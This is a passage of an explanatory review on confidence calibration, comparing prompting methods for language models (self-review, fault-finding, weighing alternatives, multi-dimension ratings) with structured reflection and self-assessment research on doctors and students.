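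Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, whether or not the model went on to solve the task. Claude's estimates fell further on tasks it solved (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points). Three quarters of the way through a task, its average estimate was ten points below its true success rate.

The estimates made during the work nevertheless had some of the best calibration in the study. GPT's ECE was 0.19 after 75% of the steps, and Claude's was 0.19 at the halfway point, both lower than with bug-finding. The paper's claim that bug-finding gives the best calibration is therefore true only in comparison with estimates made before or after the work. But GPT's AUROC at the 75% mark was only 0.53.

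Kaddour and colleagues also combined the estimate made before the work with the one from the ordinary review, taking the average, the lower or the higher of the two. The lower estimate gave better calibration than ordinary review, with an ECE of 0.32 for GPT and 0.31 for Claude, but bug-finding gave better calibration still. The higher estimate had the worst calibration (0.44 and 0.46) and the best AUROC (0.68 and 0.65). For Gemini, whose early estimates were nearly all close to 100%, no combination raised AUROC above 0.53.

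In a check on 25 tasks, the reviewers were overconfident on average about both their own model's patches and the other model's, so favouring their own model's work does not fully explain their overconfidence. GPT's average confidence was 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% in its own and 91% in GPT's.

### Fault-finding in other tasks

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested a similar instruction on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Each model answered short-answer questions and rated its confidence. The researchers then gave its reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked for a new rating of the original answer. They used a neutral prompt, a prompt with an instruction to find flaws in the reasoning, and a third with the same instruction but without the earlier rating.

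Averaged over three models and three difficult sets of questions, the neutral prompt made ECE marginally worse. The two flaw-finding prompts generally reduced it, most of all on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. This fits the human experiments, which suggest that rereading alone is not enough. The results varied by model, however. Flaw-finding improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident after rereading its reasoning, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. Mei and colleagues do not report discrimination and can only speculate about why Claude differed.

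Asking a model to find faults can also make it report faults that are not there. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met a written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. The longest prompt also asked the model to explain the problem and fix the code if it answered no. Models rejected many more correct programs when given the longest prompt. Farrag (2026), who repeated the experiment with six newer models in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, reports an average increase of 18.8 percentage points.

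Farrag found a much smaller effect, and part of the original problem came from the benchmark. One set of tests never ran its checks, and 79 programs that an audit had passed as correct contained defects. After Farrag corrected the labels, models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs with the short prompt and 5.9% with the long one. They wrongly accepted about 1% of faulty programs with either prompt. The explanations were also useful, since 93% of the models' fixes for the faulty programs they rejected passed the tests.

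Neither study measured confidence. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the written objection could not inform the verdict, although some models may have reasoned before replying. In the work on coding agents, reviewers accepted far too many of the large SWE-bench Pro patches, and extra suspicion helped. On short programs, the models already caught 99% of the faulty ones, so extra suspicion could catch few more and risked rejecting correct programs. Fischhoff and colleagues had the same worry about people taking an easy quiz.

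### Weighing alternative answers

A model can also consider other possible answers instead of looking for faults in its own. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues introduced a prompt, usually called top-k, that asks for a fixed number of guesses and a probability for each. The guess with the highest probability becomes the answer. According to *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025), the prompt drew on work by Lord and colleagues and by Mussweiler and colleagues on considering the opposite. A 2024 method by Moxin Li and colleagues had the model justify each candidate answer before rating its confidence, much as Sieck and colleagues had people explain each option in turn.

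Xu and colleagues included top-k in the comparison described earlier. Top-k reduced ECE, averaged over the nine sets of science questions, from 0.270 to 0.172 for Llama 3 70B, from 0.332 to 0.163 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 0.232 to 0.217 for GPT-4o. With top-k, Claude also answered about 4% fewer of the questions correctly. Hiding the answer worked better for all three models.

Top-k can produce probabilities that add up to more than 100%. A model may give one guess 70% and another 40%, although at most one can be right. Wang and colleagues instead ask the model to list every plausible answer and give probabilities that add up to 100%. For questions without listed options, the model can assign some of the total to "none of the above". The table compares this method with a single rating and with top-k using two guesses, and shows ECE followed by AUROC.

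| Model and type of question | One answer, one rating | Two guesses | All plausible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263, 0.648 | 0.178, 0.734 | 0.136, 0.760 |
| GPT-4.1, open | 0.277, 0.679 | 0.186, 0.705 | 0.100, 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-V3, multiple choice | 0.241, 0.689 | 0.195, 0.707 | 0.143, 0.733 |
| DeepSeek-V3, open | 0.285, 0.712 | 0.242, 0.671 | 0.094, 0.731 |

Accuracy hardly changed. As in Sieck and colleagues' experiment, some of the drop in ECE is an arithmetic effect. But AUROC rose in every row, by as much as 0.11, and the multiple-choice sets contain more than 15,000 questions. This is better evidence of improved discrimination than any of the fault-finding studies provides.

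Much of the benefit comes from making the probabilities add up to 100%. When Wang and colleagues dropped this requirement for GPT-4.1, its AUROC on multiple-choice questions fell to 0.680. Dividing each probability by their total afterwards brought it back to 0.750, almost as high as when the model balanced them itself. On open questions, however, the same division lowered AUROC from 0.733 to 0.674, so it can't always replace the instruction.

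The method fails when a model has no real alternatives to weigh. On olympiad mathematics, it lowered the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 73% to 67% and its AUROC from 0.741 to 0.653. Wang and colleagues explain that a chain of mathematical steps leads to one result, so other answers are hard to produce. Training the model to use the method largely removed the problem. Reasoning models may also have less to gain. When Mei and colleagues asked reasoning models for five guesses, calibration was on average about the same as with a plain request, perhaps because such models already consider alternatives before they answer. The models in the table were not reasoning models, so the gains may not carry over to newer models that reason by default.

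### Rating each alternative separately

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* argues against rating the candidate answers together. A model that sees them side by side can use arithmetic to make its confidence ratings add up, which hides the warning sign described earlier, high total confidence across answers that the model judges one at a time.

The method in that paper has the model produce alternatives to its answer, called distractors, and rate each in a separate request. It then divides the rating of the original answer by the total:

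adjusted confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ wₖcₖ)

Here c₀ is the rating of the original answer and cₖ the rating of distractor k. The weight wₖ is small if the distractor repeats another one or does not contradict the answer. Suppose a model is asked what year the Suez Canal opened and rates 1859 at 80%, then separately rates 1869 at 70% and 1860 at 10%. Its adjusted confidence in 1859 is 80/160, or 50%. The 1 in the formula prevents the adjustment from raising a rating when the total is below 100%.

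The full method, DINCO, averages this figure with the agreement among several sampled answers. For Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, the adjustment alone cut ECE from 0.240 to 0.171 and raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853, and the full method reached 0.097 and 0.879. The adjustment needs its weights, which come from a second, smaller model that judges which answers contradict each other. Without them, ECE rose to 0.358, worse than with no adjustment, because different wordings of the same answer counted as competing answers.

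Those ratings came from token probabilities. The results are less encouraging when models state percentages instead, as the table shows for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. Each method used about ten requests or guesses per question.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Several guesses rated in one prompt | 0.338 | 0.632 |
| Each answer rated separately, then adjusted | 0.213 | 0.607 |
| The same, averaged with agreement among samples | 0.161 | 0.605 |
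| Agreement among samples alone | 0.220 | 0.750 |

Rating the distractors separately produced much more realistic percentages than rating the guesses together, but it was no better at identifying wrong answers. Asking the question again and counting matching answers identified them far better. The full method reached an AUROC of 0.786 with token probabilities. Checking rival answers therefore seems sound, but stated percentages may be too coarse to benefit from it.

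### Overreaction to opposing advice

Asking a model for counter-evidence relies on the model giving an objection about as much weight as it deserves. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested this with outside advice. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. It then received advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and gave a final answer. The other model did not exist, so the researchers could choose whether the advice supported the first answer, opposed it or was neutral.

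The researchers also varied whether Gemma could see its first answer, either leaving it in the conversation or replacing it with "xx". They had recorded the probability of each option when Gemma first answered, so they knew its initial confidence even when the answer was hidden. Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they would remember their answers.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when given no advice. Its preference for the visible answer disappeared when the researchers attributed that answer to a different model, which fits the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

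To judge the reaction to advice, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with Bayes' rule, which gives the confidence that an ideal reasoner would have. Let p be the initial confidence in the chosen answer and r the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees. With two options,

new confidence = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r)

If p is 0.8 and r is 0.7, opposing advice should lower the model's confidence to 0.24/0.38, or 0.63, and the model should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. In this example, a fall of that size would lower its confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with its answer moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

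Uninformative advice also affected Gemma's answers. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question does no better than chance, so the formula leaves p unchanged when r is 0.5. But when such an adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77.

When the first answer was visible, the two biases partly cancelled out. Seeing the answer raised confidence by about 21 points, and after allowing for this, the researchers found that opposing advice still had twice the proper effect. In the example, the boost and the overreaction together would leave confidence at about 0.67, close to the correct 0.63. Across all cases with opposing advice, final confidence was on average 9 points too high when the answer was visible and 30 points too low when it was hidden. Near-correct confidence could therefore result from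 two opposite errors, and a prompt change that removes only one of them might make the rating worse.

GPT-4o also showed both biases. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, but deference alone would also make them overvalue agreement, which Gemma hardly did. *CaliDist* (2026) inserts distracting statements into the prompt and estimates a model's confidence from how stable the answer remains.

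Unlike this advice, an objection that a model writes itself comes with no stated accuracy and is the model's own text. If the model treats the objection like outside criticism, its confidence may fall too far, whether or not the objection is sound. That would resemble GPT's result in the bug-finding study, where estimates fell equally on good and bad patches. If the model defends the answer it can see, it may dismiss the objection, as the reviewer did with the authentication error. Models can also stay confident when opposed in a debate. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) had ten models argue in pairs and privately rate their chances after each round. Both sides tended to expect victory, although only one could win.

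An objection should lower confidence only to the extent that the model produces such objections more often for wrong answers than for right ones. A model can criticise almost any answer when prompted to, so the mere existence of an objection should not change confidence. But suppose a search finds a serious fault in 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If confidence starts at 80%, finding such a fault should lower it to 57%, and finding none should raise it to 89%. A prompt that lowers confidence in both cases makes the model more cautious without using the result of the search.

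## Structured reflection in medicine and education

Structured reflection means answering a fixed sequence of questions about one's own reasoning before settling on a judgement. For example, a doctor might have to write down what supports her diagnosis, what conflicts with it, and what else could explain the symptoms. This is more specific than thinking for longer, because she knows what to look for. It also differs from feedback, because nobody tells her whether she was right. Considering the opposite is usually one of the steps.

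Most of the research comes from medicine and is about whether reflection improves diagnoses. Few studies have tested whether it also helps doctors know when their diagnoses are wrong.

### The procedure for doctors

Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt of Erasmus University Rotterdam developed the best-known version with their colleagues, and call it deliberate reflection. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* and Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, describe slightly different forms of it. Combining the two gives these steps:

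1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. Go back to the case and list the findings that support the diagnosis.
3. List the findings that conflict with it.
4. List the findings one would expect if the diagnosis were right, but which are absent.
5. Name alternative diagnoses and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose a final one.

Suppose a 34-year-old woman has had loose stools and bloating for eight months. She has lost five kilos and has iron-deficiency anaemia. She has no abdominal pain, and her blood tests show no inflammation. Her doctor first thinks of irritable bowel syndrome, which is common, and then works through the steps.

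| Diagnosis | Supports it | Conflicts with it | Expected but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irritable bowel syndrome | Loose stools, bloating | Weight loss, anaemia | Abdominal pain |
| Coeliac disease | Loose stools, bloating, weight loss, anaemia | Nothing | Nothing essential |
| Crohn's disease | Loose stools, weight loss, anaemia | No inflammation in blood tests | Abdominal pain |

The doctor now ranks coeliac disease (an immune reaction to gluten) first and orders an antibody test. The anaemia was in the notes from the start, but she had no reason to dwell on it while thinking of irritable bowel syndrome. The fourth step is useful because a case history mostly describes the symptoms a patient has, so a missing one is easy to overlook.

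Mamede, Hautz and colleagues (2020) give the same explanation for the benefit in *Think Twice*. Reflection helps doctors notice relevant findings they first overlooked or misinterpreted. It should therefore help only those who know enough to recognise what a finding means. A doctor who has never learned that coeliac disease can cause anaemia would gain nothing from looking at the blood test again.

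### Effects on diagnosis

Early results were promising. According to Mamede and colleagues, diagnostic accuracy in studies of difficult cases rose by 40% or more after deliberate reflection, which would be a rise from 30% to 42% of cases, for example. Reflection also corrected mistakes that researchers had induced by first presenting doctors with a different disease that looked similar. In a systematic review led by Lambe, guided reflection was the most consistently successful way to improve diagnostic reasoning, with positive results in five studies.

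Her own trial with Hevey and Kelly, in which 186 medical students diagnosed four written cases, found no benefit. One group gave only a first impression. The other two groups also completed a reflection table, one with two alternative diagnoses and the other with six.

| Group | First diagnosis right | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
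| Two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The students who reflected usually thought of the right diagnosis, but often did not choose it. They kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. When they changed it, they went from right to wrong 40 times and from wrong to right 30 times. Their difficulty was in the final ranking, which requires telling a good answer from a bad one, and the table of evidence did not make them able to do that.

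Lambe and colleagues suggest that students already analyse cases carefully because they have too little experience to rely on intuition, so a reflection exercise adds little. The students' lack of knowledge could also explain the result. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an experiment in which conscious deliberation made residents (doctors in specialist training) more accurate on complex cases but students less accurate.

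Across the wider literature, the average benefit is small. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), a meta-analysis, covers tools meant to improve clinical reasoning, including deliberate reflection. After the researchers excluded three studies that trained people to use the tool beforehand, the tools improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.29), so the average person using one would do better than about 58% of people without one. The researchers found no feature of the tools or users that reliably led to a larger benefit.

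### Which part of the procedure helps

Deliberate reflection gives doctors more time, a second look at the case, a list of alternatives and a fixed order for considering them. Any of these could explain the benefit.

Telling doctors to take more time does not seem to be enough to make their diagnoses more accurate. Mamede and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors told to be careful and reflective were no more accurate than those told to be quick. In their own experiment, they asked 167 doctors who had just taken the Swiss examination in internal medicine to diagnose eight difficult cases quickly and then return to each one. Each doctor received one of four instructions for the second look. The table shows their average scores, from 0 for a wrong diagnosis to 1 for a right one.

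| Instruction for the second look | Time spent on it | First score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 seconds | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| List supporting findings | 108 seconds | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| List conflicting findings | 117 seconds | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| List both | 129 seconds | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26, and the gain did not differ reliably between groups. The group without instructions gained only 0.02, and the paper reports a reliable gain only for all four groups together, so these figures do not establish Mamede and colleagues' conclusion that returning to the case was enough to improve accuracy. The other groups gained between 0.04 and 0.07, but they also spent 29 to 50 seconds longer on each case. If the instructions did help, the extra time could be the reason. Looking for conflicting findings had no apparent advantage, since the doctors who listed only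 supporting findings gained the most.

In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) also found that a second look without guidance did little to correct errors. They had 47 residents diagnose 16 cases and then let them revise any diagnosis. The residents revised only 8% of their diagnoses. They corrected 16 wrong or partly right diagnoses and made three right ones worse, but 420 remained wrong or only partly right. The diagnoses they revised had initially scored 0.64 out of 2, compared with 1.25 for the rest, so the residents had some idea of where their errors were. But they missed most of them, and spent an average of only 17 seconds per case on the second look.

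It is unclear how much doctors need to see the case again. Half of Monteiro's residents could reread the full case, while the others saw only a photograph of the patient and the main complaint. Those with the full case made 38 of the 60 revisions, but access to it did not affect accuracy. In contrast, Sibbald, de Bruin and Cavalcanti (2013), in *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis*, found that a checklist improved residents' diagnoses on a heart examination simulator only if they could examine the simulator again. A second look may matter more in a heart examination, because a resident who missed a murmur the first time has no record of it to think about.

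The evidence on asking for alternative diagnoses is also mixed. Mamede and colleagues suspect that their gains were smaller than in earlier studies because they did not ask doctors to name alternatives and examine each one. But the earlier procedure also took five to seven minutes per case, compared with about two in their experiment. In Lambe and colleagues' trial, asking students for six alternatives worked no better than asking for two, although those asked for six gave only three on average.

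None of these experiments compared the full procedure with a free review of the same length, so we cannot tell whether doctors benefit from the structure or simply from spending more time with the evidence.

### Effects on confidence

Reflection could make a doctor's confidence more accurate even without changing her diagnosis, because finding facts that conflict with it should make her less sure. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) tested this with 61 final-year medical students in Brazil, in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*. The students had 30 seconds to diagnose each of 12 pictures of skin conditions and rate their confidence. One group then spent three and a half minutes on deliberate reflection, with two alternative diagnoses, while the other spent the same time searching a word puzzle for unrelated medical terms.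 Both groups then gave a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating.

| Pictures | Right, puzzle group | Right, reflection group | Confidence, puzzle group | Confidence, reflection group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 38% | 50% | 59% | 64% |
| Six easier ones | 60% | 77% | 66% | 69% |
| Six harder ones | 17% | 23% | 52% | 59% |

Reflection improved diagnostic accuracy by about six points relative to the comparison group. The difference in final accuracy was 11 points, but the reflection group had started about five points ahead. Waiting alone did not help the students who did a puzzle, but the puzzle also kept them from studying the picture, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the structured questions from that of extra time with the evidence.

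Neither confidence nor calibration differed reliably between the groups. Overconfidence was 20 points in the puzzle group and 15 in the reflection group. This difference came entirely from the reflection group's more accurate diagnoses, as confidence was, if anything, higher after reflection. The study was small, and its results are compatible with reflection reducing overconfidence by as much as 14 points or increasing it by about four. The result is even less certain because the researchers assigned whole clinical rotations to each group rather than individual students.

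On the easier pictures, reflection replaced six points of overconfidence with eight points of underconfidence. Costa Filho and colleagues point out that this eliminated overconfidence, but it did not improve calibration. Confidence also did not follow difficulty more closely. Students who reflected were 54 points more accurate on the easier pictures than on the harder ones, but only 10 points more confident. In the puzzle group, the differences were 43 and 14 points. The researchers did not measure discrimination between individual diagnoses, and these figures do not suggest that it improved.

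In the trial by Lambe and colleagues, students' confidence barely changed from the start to the end of the exercise, whether they were asked to name two alternatives or six. Asking for six did not backfire by making students more confident, but this was a weak test because those students named only about one more alternative than those asked for two.

### Predicting exam scores

In classroom studies, students usually predict their score on a whole exam, so researchers can measure calibration but not whether a student knows which of her answers are wrong. *Opportunities for Self-Evaluation Increase Student Calibration in an Introductory Biology Course* compared two sections of a university course. In one, 290 students learned that people tend to overestimate their abilities and could practise retrieving the material. They scored higher on the first exam and were better calibrated than 251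 students in the other section. But the sections had different instructors, and retrieval practice may have improved both learning and self-assessment without any reflection.

Other studies have separated high and low performers. In 2008 Douglas Hacker, Linda Bol and Keith Bahbahani reported a semester-long study of 137 students that tested written reflection and incentives for accurate predictions. Higher-scoring students predicted their scores accurately from the start and did not improve much. Lower-scoring students were less accurate, but those offered incentives improved. In 2011 Tyler Miller and Lisa Geraci found that incentives with minimal feedback had no effect. With more concrete feedback, low-scoring students made better predictions, but their exam scores did not rise. Neither study gives good evidence that reflection alone makes predictions more accurate.

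Part of the difference in self-assessment between high and low performers is arithmetic. If every student in a class predicts 75%, a student who scores 55% is overconfident by 20 points and one who scores 90% is underconfident by 15. The low scorer looks less self-aware, although both made the same guess.

### Training people to monitor themselves

*Meta-analysis of Interventions for Monitoring Accuracy in Problem Solving* (Janssen and Lazonder, 2024) combined 35 studies that tried to help students judge how well they had solved problems or would solve later ones. The help made these judgements more accurate by an average of 0.25 standard deviations, but the improvement varied with the type of help.

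| Type of help | Studies | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing what one knows about the whole problem | 9 | 0.38 | 0.18 to 0.58 |
| Thinking about the choice and use of strategies | 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.70 |
| Learning or explaining the steps of a solution | 3 | 0.27 | −0.07 to 0.60 |
| Comparing one's work or judgement with a standard | 11 | 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.54 |
| Training in monitoring | 4 | 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.36 |
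| Changing when or how often students judge | 2 | −0.40 | −0.52 to −0.29 |

Structured reflection is closest to the second row, which has the largest effect but includes only three studies. Comparing one's work with a standard, such as the correct answer, is a form of feedback. Janssen and Lazonder suggest that training in monitoring did not reliably help because it taught students to check their steps without giving them a standard to check against. A student who misunderstands a method can check every step carefully and still miss the error.

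The last row does not necessarily contradict the large benefit of delay for word pairs. In only one of its two studies was there a delay, with children waiting before they judged their performance in mathematics. In the other, adults rated their confidence more often. Unlike with word pairs, waiting after a mathematics problem may only make students forget where they struggled.

The setting also mattered. The average effect was 0.65 in laboratory studies but only 0.16 in classrooms.

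### Warnings and feedback about memory illusions

Telling people why they misjudge their memory often fails to correct the error. Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf (2026) review several examples in *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*. In one, people expected to remember large words better even after researchers warned them that type size would not affect their memory. In another, people underestimated how much further study would help them, even after a reminder to take it into account. Experience did not fix such errors either. After trying two study methods, people often learned which one worked better in general but did not apply this when they judged how likely they were to remember individual words.

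Navarro-Báez and colleagues then tried much more detailed feedback. In their first experiment, 156 students completed three rounds of study and testing, with 40 new words in each round. Some words appeared in large type and others in small. After first seeing a word, students learned whether they would see it again before the test, and then rated their chance of recalling it. Seeing a word twice greatly improved recall, but students hardly accounted for this in their ratings. Type size affected their ratings far more than their recall.

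After each round, one group saw which words they had recalled, sorted by type size and number of presentations. A second group also saw the rating they had given each word. A third saw average results from earlier participants, with an explanation of the two errors, and a fourth received no feedback. No type of feedback corrected either error better than no feedback. The influence of type size shrank over the three rounds in all four groups.

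In later experiments, the researchers combined these kinds of feedback and explained to students how the illusions arise, for example that words in large type can seem easier to learn. In one experiment, this made students take more account of the second presentation, but the next experiment did not replicate the result.

Feedback did not clearly improve discrimination either. In the last round of the first experiment, gamma was 0.26 without feedback and between 0.25 and 0.31 with it. In a more sensitive analysis, students' ratings became better predictors of recall over the rounds, and improved more with feedback. But in the second experiment, ratings predicted recall less well in the group with feedback than in the group without it.

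Average confidence changed much more easily. In the first experiment, students were overconfident by about five points in the first round and underconfident by about three in the second, whether or not they received feedback. They lowered their ratings overall but still rated large words too high.

Warnings have worked in two studies that gave people detailed information tailored to them. In Miller and Geraci's study of exam predictions, one of the two, students learned how far off their own predictions had been.

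## Structured reflection and ratings on several dimensions in language models

A prompt can take a language model through fixed steps, much as a form takes a doctor through a diagnosis. In most such prompts, the steps are about the question, for example considering what else the answer could be. Bhattacharyya and colleagues instead asked models about their own performance. Their results underlie the suggestion that a model should consider several dimensions before giving a final rating.

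### Seven ratings instead of one

The dimensions come from appraisal theory, which psychologists use mainly to explain emotions. It holds that people evaluate a situation in several ways at once. A student who opens an exam paper, for example, judges how much work it will take, whether she can do it, and how pleasant and important it is. If self-evaluation has several parts, a single confidence rating may leave out useful information. The researchers therefore had models rate six other dimensions as well as confidence.

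| Dimension | What the model rated | Why the researchers included it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | How much effort it spent | People have limited working memory, and hard tasks use more of it |
| Understanding | How well it understood the problem | Readers monitor their comprehension, and sometimes misjudge it |
| Ability | How able it was to solve the task | People judge whether they can cope, as in a feeling of knowing |
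| Pleasantness | How pleasant the task was | It is a basic appraisal, with links to performance in people |
| Self-esteem | How the task affected its self-esteem | Success at learning tends to raise self-esteem |
| Goal relevance | Whether the task helped or hindered its goals | Relevance affects how people regulate their work |

Twelve models answered questions from 38 tasks in eight domains, from code debugging to moral reasoning. The standard tasks came from an older benchmark collection, and the hard ones came from newer tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. Each model rated all seven dimensions from 1 to 10 in the same reply as its answer, with confidence always last.

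Ratings of effort and ability were usually the best predictors of errors. On standard tasks, the best single dimension had an AUROC 10.1 points (0.101) above that of confidence for proprietary models and 8.4 points above it for open ones. On hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 points for proprietary models and 8.9 for open ones. Pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance predicted little. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its advantage, but each model gave about 3,000 answers at each level of difficulty, so luck can explain only a small part of these gains.

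Part of effort's advantage may come from how models use the scale. Effort ratings covered the whole range, while confidence ratings varied much less and so produced more ties. The difference also appears in resolution (higher is better), which the table gives for the hard tasks.

| Model | Effort | Ability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | 0.070 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.054 | 0.071 | 0.045 |
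| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.052 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.058 | 0.052 | 0.044 |
| Qwen 3 30B (reasoning) | 0.049 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.011 |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that effort was the best calibrated of the seven dimensions, but this result is less meaningful. Effort is not a probability, so they rescaled the ratings on each dimension to run from 0 to 1 and reversed effort. If a model used the whole scale, an effort rating of 7 became a one-in-three chance of success, although nobody had told the model that a 7 meant this. On hard tasks, where models usually fail, a rating in the upper middle of the effort scale converts to a probability near the true success rate by coincidence.

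### Knowing which tasks are hard

Most of these figures pool very different tasks. A model that rates chess puzzles as harder than reading comprehension can score well even if its ratings don't separate its right chess answers from its wrong ones. This problem is clearest in a comparison the researchers ran on five tasks, where average accuracy ranged from 4% for pronouncing Japanese characters to 89% for causal reasoning. In that comparison, ability ratings had an AUROC of 0.89 for GPT, the same as the confidence it gave with the top-k prompt. Effort ratings had AUROCs of 0.89 for Qwen and 0.83 for Llama, well above those for the confidence these models gave after reasoning step by step.

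The ratings seem to reflect more than task difficulty. The competence ratings (effort, ability and understanding) largely kept their predictive value after the researchers controlled for outside ratings of task difficulty, and effort largely kept its value after they controlled for prompt and response length. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, so the ratings depend on the model as well as the task.

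The researchers then sorted the tasks by the kind of thinking involved. Effort was most often the best predictor for tasks that need reasoning, while ability and confidence were more often the best for tasks that need recall. This is plausible, since a model can retrieve a wrong date with as little effort as a right one. But the analysis only counts how often each rating was the best predictor, not by how much. The pattern is also less clear when the tasks are sorted by subject. On the hard set, confidence was most often the best predictor for coding and mathematics, which both need a lot of reasoning. Each of those subjects consisted of a single benchmark, so knowing which benchmark is hard could not improve the predictions.

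People may differ from models here. In research that Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite, people's confidence predicted success on short logic tasks better than their effort ratings did.

### Averaging the ratings makes them worse

Seven ratings are more useful than one only if they are combined well. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared a plain average with random forests and gradient boosting, which both fit many small decision trees to answers whose outcomes are known. The table shows the change in AUROC compared with confidence alone.

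| Method | Proprietary, standard | Open, standard | Proprietary, hard | Open, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Random forest | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.15 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.11 | +0.17 |

A plain average gives every rating the same weight, including those that have little to do with whether an answer is right. For example, a model might rate its confidence at 9 and pleasantness at 4 for a right answer, and confidence at 7 and pleasantness at 8 for a wrong one. Confidence alone would rank the right answer first, but the averages are 6.5 and 7.5, so the wrong answer ranks first. A method fitted to past answers can give pleasantness almost no weight.

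Unlike ordinary recalibration, the fitted methods can raise AUROC. But they need graded answers and may partly learn which patterns of ratings go with which task. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which fits the method to four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest. If they split the data by answer, as is usual, every task appeared in both parts. The methods could perform worse on an unfamiliar kind of task.

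This result is a reason for caution about the proposal, because a model that deliberates over several dimensions and then gives one rating has to weigh them itself, with no record of which ones have predicted its errors.

### Rating before deciding whether to answer

In another experiment, six models worked on the hard tasks and could abstain. In some conditions they first had to rate their confidence, the effort they would need, their ability, or all three. The table shows accuracy on the questions each model chose to answer. The share of questions Claude answered is calculated from its abstention rates on the individual tasks.

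| Condition | Claude | Share Claude answered | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 28.2% | 100% | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| May abstain | 32.2% | 85% | 44.4% | 44.8% |
| Rates confidence first | 35.2% | 74% | 45.7% | 45.6% |
| Rates effort first | 39.4% | 67% | 46.9% | 45.7% |
| Rates ability first | 37.4% | 68% | 46.2% | 43.5% |
| Rates all three first | 41.5% | 69% | 53.4% | 45.8% |

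The highest figures for Claude and DeepSeek, 41.5% and 53.4%, are probably mistakes. The paper also gives each model's abstention rate and accuracy on every task, which together imply 37.0% for Claude and 47.7% for DeepSeek. The same calculation reproduces all the other figures for these two models to within half a point. If these figures are right, rating all three dimensions worked worse than rating effort alone for Claude and only about a point better for DeepSeek, so the experiment gives little reason to think several ratings are better than one well-chosen rating.

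Rating effort first raised Claude's accuracy by about seven points compared with free abstention, and about six of those points came from the change in which tasks it answered. Much of the improvement came from avoiding the hardest benchmark, the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Claude skipped 0.6% of these when it could abstain freely and 67% when it rated effort first. The questions it still answered were no easier for it, since its accuracy on them was 3.1%, compared with 4.1% when it had to answer everything. On a set of obscure factual questions, Claude did pick out the ones it knew, and its accuracy was 22% when it had to answer, 44% when it could abstain, and 50% when it also rated effort. Avoiding the hardest benchmark is useful in practice, but it requires only a rough idea of which kinds of question are too hard.

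Bhattacharyya and colleagues also score abstention by F1, which combines precision (the share of skipped questions that the model would have got wrong) with recall (the share of would-be errors that it skipped). Claude's F1 rose from 0.32 with free abstention to 0.59 after rating effort and 0.58 after rating all three. But when most answers are wrong, a model can get a high F1 by skipping often, and Claude would have scored 0.84 by skipping every question.

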